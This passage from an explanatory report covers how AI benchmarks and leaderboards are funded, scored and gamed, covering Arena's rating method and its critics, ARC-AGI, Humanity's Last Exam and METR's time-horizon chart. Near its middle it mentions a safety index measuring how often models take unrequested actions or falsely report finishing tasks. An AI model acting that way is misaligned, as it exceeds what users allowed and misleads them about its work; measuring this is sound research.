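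According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer of the verifiers at launch. It could use them to check many attempts quickly, and perhaps to train its models. Anyone else can email a solution to Epoch AI and wait for a reply. OpenAI may therefore have a practical advantage, but the harm to the benchmark is much smaller, because a model that produces a valid answer to an unsolved problem has discovered something new, however its developer trained it.

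## Leaderboard companies paid by the developers they rank

Epoch AI relies heavily on philanthropy and takes some commissions from developers, but other evaluators are businesses whose main customers are the developers they rank. They publish free rankings, which attract users and press coverage, and sell developers private tests and more detailed analysis. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026.

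### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Models meet opponents of different strength, so a simple count of wins would flatter a model that met weak ones. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and video games. Each AI model i has a positive strength π_i, and the probability that it beats model j is:

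P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena's software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It then converts these strengths to points, on a scale where a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points more.

Suppose model A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against model B. The best estimate is that A is 600/400 = 1.5 times as strong as B, which gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B wins two-thirds of its votes against model C, B is twice as strong as C and leads it by about 120 points. A must then be three times as strong as C and should win 75% of votes against it, even though voters have never compared the two.

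This inference lets Arena rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. It can be wrong if the people who compared A with B wanted different things from the people who compared B with C.

### From research project to business

According to Arena, by April 2025 users had voted on more than 400 public models, and developers had used the site to run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. The project became a company that month. LMArena had not fully worked out how to make money, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would speed up their work.

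In September 2025, LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations to developers and other businesses. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed results based on votes by the site's users, samples of the underlying feedback, and agreed delivery times.

The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena may not earn $100 million over the following year. The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October.

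Arena's more than 10 million monthly users have cast over 82 million votes, unpaid, in return for free access to the models. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that pay people to produce training data. Developers therefore buy Arena's analysis of the votes partly to improve their models. A customer that succeeds should rise in the public ranking, even if Arena treats every model the same.

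Arena's stated policy is to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, regardless of any commercial interest.

### Testing many variants and releasing one

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), dates from before Arena sold anything. The study used 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

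"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that in the first three months of 2025, Arena's main leaderboard had 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from universities. Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. Developers received the results privately and could choose which version to release.

This choice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant's score will be about 20 points too high. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of variants.

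| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. By a rough calculation, a model's score would have that error after 1,200 votes against similar opponents, and Arena's current minimum is 1,000 votes. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes, a difference few users would notice, but the lead can move it up several places in the ranking. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

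LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of error.

LMArena had a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from private testing at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied LMArena's reply, argues that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to choose. The note also distinguishes a variant that scores higher by luck from one that really is better. Choosing the better variant gives users a better model, and its higher score is correct.

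LMArena estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This fits the arithmetic above, since 3,000 votes would cut the standard error to about 6 points, and the best of 50 variants would then score about 14 points too high. The effect of luck is therefore probably much closer to LMArena's estimate than to either of the paper's, though it will be larger in tests with fewer votes.

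LMArena also replied that new votes correct a published score. If the site pools old and new votes, a model that starts with 20 undeserved points after 1,200 votes will still have 7.5 of them after 2,000 new votes, and 2 after 10,800 new votes. But those votes arrive after the release announcement has already brought the developer publicity.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it undisclosed, but LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had published rules letting developers test unreleased models anonymously, get the results in private and withdraw a model. LMArena said every developer had the same right to test as many variants as the site could handle, and counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere itself in 2025. It promised that its next policy would explicitly allow developers to test several variants. Developers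 that had not known they could ask to do this were at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone meant to keep it from them.

### Unequal shares of votes and data

Arena decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all votes, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. More votes make a score more precise. They also give the developer more data, because a company that runs its own API sees every prompt Arena's users send to its model.

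The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 models whose developers had also released their code and data received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, which is close to the paper's combined 38.6% for its two groups of open models. OpenAI and Google together received about as much data as all 124 open models, and LMArena considers this reasonable because it shows users the best models more often.

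To test how useful the data are, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. An AI judge picked the better answer to each prompt. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
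|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, but general knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment. The objection matters because a model trained on Arena's conversations might please an AI judge more than it pleases people. Arena-Hard scores have closely tracked the site's rankings in the past, so some gain with human voters is likely, but its size is unknown.

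Users also repeat prompts, so old data helps predict new tests. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones. The researchers simulated a ranking of four models and retired one halfway through, while users' requests were shifting from one kind of task to another. The final order of the four changed because the retired model's old results no longer reflected what users were asking for.

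### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. Extra votes would not have corrected this, because they would still have been votes for the experimental version.

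In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

Meta had tested its 27 private variants just before this release, but luck probably explains little of the fall. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, nine models fitted into a gap of 38 points, so a drop of 30 places probably meant losing far more than the 20 points that choosing the best of 27 would add. Arena's users did prefer the experimental version, and their votes were a fair measure of it, but Meta did not release that model. OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath was similarly for a version of o3 that customers could not buy.

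### What Arena changed

Arena now has rules to prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must do so within two weeks. It must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. If the developer breaks these terms, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can retest the model.

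Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and it keeps a public list of retired models. These changes answer several criticisms in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but Arena has not adopted the recommendation that mattered most to the paper's researchers, which was to publish every score, including those of private variants. It also has not set a fixed limit of the kind they proposed, such as three variants at a time. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena ranks a codenamed model only if the developer releases it.

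A developer can legitimately use private testing to find out that people dislike a model before it reaches customers. This use doesn't require Arena to keep the other versions' scores secret after the release. If Arena published them alongside the winning version's score, readers could see how many versions the developer had tried and discount the result accordingly.

Volunteers may also be doing more work for developers than they realise. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* reserves at least 20% of votes for pairs of public models, so up to 80% of votes could involve unreleased models. Arena gives developers the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

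In October 2026 Arena extended its rankings to safety. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding round, describes a new index of how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the early results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. In the same announcement, Arena presented itself as the neutral third party the world needs. There is no evidence that having OpenAI as a customer affected Arena's index, but a full list of customers and their spending would let outsiders check whether developers that pay more also rank higher.

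### Other companies that rank their customers

Design Arena, where people compare models' visual and web designs, has grown quickly on the same business model as Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates the company's annualised revenue at $60 million in July 2026, a year after the site started with eight models and about 3,000 users. Most of the growth came from contracts with leading developers, which buy private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results for launch day. Even so, The Next Web described Arena in June 2026 as having no direct competitor left after a similar site called Yupp closed.

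Artificial Analysis runs tests itself instead of collecting votes. It publishes the main results for free and sells more detailed reports to businesses choosing between models. It also sells private benchmarking to companies that make or host models. Its founders said on the *Latent Space* podcast in early 2026 that nobody pays to appear on the public site. They also said the company tests services through accounts that the host cannot recognise, to check that ordinary customers get the same model. Selling to both sides should help keep the company honest, because businesses that buy a report to choose a model need its rankings to be accurate.

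Vals AI tests models on professional work in fields such as law, finance and tax. For some benchmarks, it publishes a few sample questions, licenses a larger private set and keeps the test itself secret. Developers can therefore buy good practice material without seeing the test. Selling practice questions is much safer than giving a funder the real ones, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, but it still favours developers that pay. In a 2025 report on legal software, Vals AI let vendors choose which of seven tasks to enter. LexisNexis withdrew its product before publication, so readers could not compare it with the others.

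The conflict is sharpest for companies that sell training data and also rank the resulting models. Scale AI, one of the largest data vendors, introduced private leaderboards in 2024. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes its later public ranking, SEAL Showdown, which uses votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. Meta, whose rivals' models Scale ranks, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion three months before SEAL Showdown launched.

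In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) argue that a data vendor can favour its clients unintentionally, because people who write training answers teach a model their own tastes and then tend to like what it produces. To simulate this, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the workforces of two imaginary vendors. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two copies on 805 new requests.

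GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its output 50.7% of the time, but Claude chose that model only 39.1% of the time. On an Arena-style scale, the model was seven points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. AI models are known to favour their own writing, so human annotators might show less bias. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings at the time. A vendor could reduce the risk by using different people for training and evaluation, and by disclosing which of the ranked developers are clients.

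### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, are a similar business that economists have studied for decades. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 the large ones began charging the companies that issue the bonds.

The rating agencies made the change at different times, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this as a natural experiment. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In between, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that who pays affects the ratings, at least for bonds.

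Credit ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model issuers that collect several ratings and publish only the best. If three agencies each make an unbiased estimate with a typical error of one grade, the highest will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average. Issuers gain almost nothing by shopping around for a simple bond, because the agencies nearly agree, but they do gain when the bond is so complex that honest experts differ. Adding agencies makes the problem worse, because the issuer has more chances of getting an overestimate.

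*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds dishonest agencies. In its model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating enough to buy it, and loses future business if investors catch it exaggerating. Exaggeration is most tempting in a boom, when few bonds default and many investors take ratings on trust. Competition can again make things worse, since an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another.

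Choosing the best of 27 private variants on Arena is almost exactly what Skreta and Veldkamp mean by ratings shopping, and so is choosing which benchmarks to report in a release announcement. If their result applies to AI, developers will have more to gain from shopping as models take on longer, more open-ended work that evaluators find hard to score consistently. New leaderboards would not solve this by themselves and could give developers more scores to choose from. Bolton and colleagues expect the most exaggeration when evaluators' revenue is growing fast and many buyers are inexperienced, and the AI boom resembles those conditions.

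The analogy to rating agencies is weaker for the public rankings. Arena and Artificial Analysis can test any model on sale without its developer's consent, so a developer cannot hide a bad score for a released model by refusing to pay. A rating agency can give every client its top grade, but a leaderboard has only one first place, so if Arena moved one paying developer up, it would push others down, including some that also pay. This protects large customers from one another but does little for a small developer that buys nothing.

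Users also find out that an AI ranking was wrong much sooner than investors find out that a bond rating was. A bond may take years to default, but Meta had released Maverick's weights, so thousands of people tried the downloadable version within days and noticed that it did not perform as well as its score suggested. A company that buys a model for an unusual task, however, may have no comparable experience to check the ranking against.

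Bolton and colleagues consider a remedy in which issuers pay a credit rating agency before they know their rating, and the agency publishes the rating whatever it is. Arena's customers already pay according to how much testing they use, which should weaken the link between a good result and a fee. But Arena has not adopted the rule of publishing every result for unreleased models.

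## How a new benchmark wins attention

Arena can charge developers for tests because millions of people already use its rankings. A new benchmark starts without an audience, even if its questions are good. ARC-AGI was little known for five years, until a cash prize and an OpenAI product launch made it famous. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, got press coverage within days of its release.

### ARC-AGI and the million-dollar prize

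François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

About 900 teams entered the first ARC-AGI contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, but the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023 were much smaller. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, which offered $1 million and required winners to publish their code. About five times as many teams entered as in 2023.

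| Year | Contest | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ARCathon | 118 |
| 2023 | ARCathon | over 265 |
| 2024 | ARC Prize, $1 million on offer | over 1,400 |
| 2025 | ARC Prize, over $725,000 on offer | 1,455 |
| 2026 | ARC Prize, $2 million on offer | 8,466 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from ARC Prize's history of the benchmark, and the latest from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 2026 total covers two contests, so it may count some teams twice.

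ARC Prize (2024) reported that, on its first day, social media posts about the launch had 675,000 views and the website had 15,000 visits. About 700 people entered the contest, and 30 teams reached the leaderboard. These figures suggest that a benchmark needs a very large audience to attract a thousand serious contestants.

Knoop put up the $1 million himself and argued that a small sum could have a large effect. No entry in 2024 reached the 85% needed for the main prize, so the organisers paid out about $125,000, an eighth of the advertised sum. Their other publicity included hundreds of hours of work on the website and a tour of 14 university AI programmes.

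### OpenAI's o3 demonstration

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt joined an OpenAI livestream to present the scores of OpenAI's new o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles within the contest's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Based on ARC Prize's later estimate of retail prices, the larger run cost $456,000, or $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle ARC Prize had paid people to solve them.

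The following month, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that ARC-AGI had been "relatively obscure" before the prize, and that after the o3 test "nearly everyone in tech has heard of it". This was the organisers' own impression, and they were about to start raising money.

The score was less exceptional than the publicity suggested. ARC Prize said in the same post that a large ensemble of contestants' cheap programs could get 81%, higher than o3's result within the spending limit, though on a different set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version that ARC Prize had tested. The score probably made news because a general-purpose model from the best-known AI company had done very well on puzzles that GPT-4o almost always failed.

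The demonstration seems to have influenced developers more than contestants. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they published with their models. The number of teams hardly changed that year, although the prize fund was smaller and the puzzles were harder. Research paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. Entries rose sharply only in 2026, when the prize fund nearly tripled.

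### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

The foundation has launched a harder version each spring since the o3 demonstration. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, eWeek reported that OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% and o3-mini scored 0%. A year later, four leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Each launch gave reporters the same simple story of ordinary people succeeding where the best AI fails.

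The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 makes that contrast sharper. The foundation scores each level of a game by how few actions the model needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes five times as many actions as that player to solve a level scores 4%, and a person who takes 1.5 times as many would score 44%. The launch coverage compared the models' efficiency scores with the share of games people could solve, which was 100%. The gap would have looked smaller if both figures had measured the same thing.

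In July 2026 OpenAI publicly disputed its low score on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first under the official harness. OpenAI probably would not have published a rebuttal if nobody followed the benchmark.

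Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that has the two features OpenAI wanted. The runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. Both exceed the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy, so the foundation either made an exception for a closely watched model or applies the limit differently to this benchmark.

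By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Contestants made similar progress on ARC-AGI-2, where Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on that contest's public leaderboard with an open-weight model, four modest graphics chips and no internet access. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

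### Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data vendor Scale AI asked experts for exam questions. The project had well-known organisers from the start because CAIS had created MMLU, a popular general knowledge test on which leading models already scored close to the maximum. CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed higher.

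Unlike ARC Prize, which paid people to beat its test, CAIS and Scale AI paid people to write questions for their exam. The payments gave the exam a large group of supporters before any model had an official score. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 people contributed, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They could tell colleagues about the exam and list the paper as a publication, and their universities had a reason to publicise it.

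The name also helped reporters, who could explain the exam by first explaining its name. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a wiki-style page, the organisers first considered a title like "The Last Stand" but rejected it as too apocalyptic. VUB, a university in Brussels, still called the chosen name "dramatic-sounding" in an article published a week after the release. Texas A&M (2026) called it apocalyptic and reassured readers that the exam did not mean the end of human relevance.

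The *New York Times* ran a column about the exam in January 2025, and a Malaysian newspaper reprinted it as *When AI passes this test, look out* (The Star, 2025). The column opened by offering readers "a new reason to be nervous about artificial intelligence". The low scores supported that message, since Scale AI reported that models had answered less than 10% of the questions correctly in the final round of testing.

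*Nature* published the paper in January 2026 under a much plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A month later, Texas A&M's article still led with the old name. But the exam was already famous by then, so the change of title doesn't show how well it would have done with a plain name from the start.

Researchers and developers took up the exam quickly. A contributor wrote in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* that the paper had 91 citations on the day in July 2025 when xAI announced a record 44.4% for Grok 4. Some of those citations may come from the paper's hundreds of co-authors. Six months later, the University of Sydney (2026) listed Grok 4 at 24.5% on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 38.3%. The higher score that xAI announced probably came from a more powerful set-up.

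### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's best-known chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Why donate?* gives the original result, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. This is about ten doublings, or more than a thousandfold increase. Steady doubling appears as a straight line if each step up the vertical axis multiplies the time by the same amount.

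Most people understand hours better than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam. Hours also have no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, so the chart can keep showing progress for years if METR can find long enough tasks. Readers can easily extend the line into the future. On a page that asks for donations, METR describes the research as "now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts", but it does not say which forecasts it means.

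METR's time horizons are easy to misread. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 27 hours, and the figure does not mean that the model can work alone for that long. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the same model could have a much shorter horizon in other fields, such as nursing or sales.

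Extending the line is risky too. A forecaster who relied on the famous seven-month doubling time would have predicted far too little progress. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought them to about seven hours by November 2026, only a quarter of what METR measured. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks, but METR now estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year instead of a little over threefold.

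### Pelicans and Pokémon

Some well-known tests began without a prize, a paper or an organisation. Enthusiasts ask each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, or watch it play a Pokémon game, and developers have since shown off results on such tests. People can see at once whether the drawing looks like a pelican, and many remember playing Pokémon. MC-Bench's Minecraft buildings have a similar appeal.

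OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 shows how much influence Pokémon has gained as a benchmark. OpenAI said the low score was surprising because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed.

Such tests work better as demonstrations than as measurements. A model may draw a good pelican once and a poor one on the next attempt, and a developer that knows the prompt can train for it. In a long game, the result also depends heavily on the harness, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

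### Advice and evidence on what makes a test spread

In their 2024 launch post, ARC Prize's organisers explained what they thought had worked. The investor Daniel Gross had advised them to treat the project like a startup, with a website that turned visitors into participants. Their main message was that ARC-AGI was easy for people and hard for AI. They put playable puzzles on the home page next to a chart showing that progress on ARC-AGI had stalled. More than 4% of visitors signed up, and the leaderboard was the second most popular page.

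This advice only partly fits the other cases. A single number and low scores at launch helped reporters explain Humanity's Last Exam, but few readers could understand its questions, let alone answer them. METR's chart also reduces progress to one number, though most people could not afford to repeat its measurements. Anyone can watch a model play Pokémon, but there is no agreed way to score it.

ARC-AGI is the best evidence that good design is not enough to win attention. From the beginning it had a single score, puzzles that people could solve, very low AI results and a format that anyone could grasp in a minute. It still attracted only 118 teams in 2022 and about 265 in 2023. The puzzles changed little between 2023 and 2024, but the prize money and promotion changed a great deal. The contest also returned to Kaggle, which already had a large audience.

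A human baseline is useful publicity, but organisers have a lot of freedom in choosing it. At the 2024 launch, ARC Prize wrongly presented its 85% target as the average human score on the public evaluation puzzles, although researchers had tested people only on an easier set. The organisers corrected the mistake within about a day and admitted that the target was "somewhat arbitrary". For ARC-AGI-2, eWeek reported an average human score of 60%, while Chollet and colleagues emphasise that at least two people solved each puzzle. Both figures can be correct, but the claim that people can solve every puzzle makes a much stronger headline.

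The numbers in these stories mostly count attention, such as views, teams and citations, so they show that a test spread but not why. ARC Prize could have tested the effect of its puzzles by showing half its visitors a home page without them and comparing the sign-up rates, but its 4% figure has no such comparison. The organisers believe the puzzles were effective because of how many people mentioned playing them. Studying only famous tests also makes it hard to tell which features helped, because some forgotten benchmarks probably had low scores, a human baseline and a clever name too.

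Chollet and colleagues argue instead, from their own experience, that the most effective benchmarks come from teams that commit to studying the technology and fixing flaws year after year. They are describing themselves, but the history of ARC-AGI fits this view. A yearly contest and a new version each spring gave people repeated reasons to pay attention, unlike a single paper.

### Whether attention or support came first

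AI developers began donating to the foundation behind ARC-AGI after the benchmark was already famous. In January 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that its founders had provided all its funding so far. Individuals such as the economist Tyler Cowen later donated, and in November the foundation announced its first donations from AI developers, 17 months after the prize launched and almost 11 months after the o3 demonstration.

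The developers may have given when they did because somebody asked them, so the delay does not prove that they were waiting for the test to become famous. McKay (2025), in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, reported that the organisation was only starting to raise funds that January. But the foundation was also in a much better position to ask, because companies already used its test to promote their products. Its November announcement noted that startups were even citing ARC-AGI scores to raise money.

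ARC Prize received early access from AI developers before it received money from them. Six months after the prize launched, OpenAI let ARC Prize test o3 before the model's release. The prize had probably made the benchmark worth showing on a livestream, and the livestream then made the benchmark far better known. In its response to the US AI Action Plan, ARC Prize used the o3 test as an example of why public evaluation matters. ARC Prize's *Community Partners* lists companies that now also offer contestants computing credits and access to models.

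Other benchmarks received support before they were well known. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems before the public had heard of the benchmark, and its o3 announcement then helped make FrontierMath famous. CAIS and Scale AI offered their $500,000 while they were still collecting questions. METR was receiving computing credits from developers in 2024, a year before its chart appeared, so the chart's popularity can't be why that support began.

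The difference may lie in what the supporter wants. OpenAI could use FrontierMath as a research target even if nobody else had heard of it, and credits cost developers little. A donation to ARC Prize gave the donor neither private puzzles nor control over the results, so its value to a developer depended much more on how many people followed the benchmark. A benchmark that offers developers no private benefit may need other funding until it finds an audience. ARC-AGI's founders provided that funding.

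## How a few benchmarks become standard and then lose their place

A benchmark becomes a standard only when rival developers keep publishing scores on it; publicity alone is not enough. Most benchmarks never become standards, and those that do can lose their place within a few years.

### What developers reported in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. The researchers chose the developers by their standing on Arena's leaderboard and in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Four of the 11 are Chinese, and the rest are American or European. The researchers read each announcement by hand and merged different names for the same test. They left out system cards because they wanted to study what developers tell the general public.

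Twenty-seven of the releases named no benchmark, and the other 112 named 231 benchmarks between them. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 each appeared in only one release. Some of this variety was unavoidable because the sample includes models that make images, audio or video, which need their own tests.

A simple count of releases would favour the tests preferred by developers that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by a popularity score that also rewards breadth:

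popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A test that nine developers each name in one release scores 9, while a test that one developer names in 36 releases scores 6.

| Rank | Benchmark | Subject | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Science | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming | 6 | 1 |
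| 4 | MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | MMMU | Questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | MMLU | General knowledge | 14 | 8 |

AIME 2025, the most frequently named benchmark, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequently named appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time, so even the most popular benchmark was of limited use for comparing models.

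The leading benchmark, AIME 2025, is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, so no AI developer had to pay anyone to write it.

Companies are nevertheless producing a growing share of the benchmarks in use. Across all the benchmarks in the study, 43.9% of authors came from industry and 39.0% from universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, the industry share was 64.5%. These figures count authors, so papers with more authors count for more. They also come from one year's announcements, so the only older benchmarks included are those still in use.

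Developers reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly made themselves, just over half of which dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Rivals also adopt some of these tests. OpenAI made SimpleQA and helped make SWE-bench Verified, and both were among the eight most popular benchmarks. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, which developers usually cover in the system card.

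Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, continued to spread after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in release announcements came after that report, even though that period covered less than half of the exam's first year. Uptake might have been faster without the criticism.

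Developers may have had a reasonable excuse. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect roughly 5% of all questions. Errors on that scale make little difference when comparing models that score 10% and 40%, but they can obscure which model is better when the leaders are two points apart.

### The earlier concentration of research

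Academic researchers relied heavily on a few tests well before today's chatbots. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied the datasets that machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, in fields such as facial recognition and translation. For each field, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. It is 0 if researchers used every dataset equally often, and 1 if they all used the same one.

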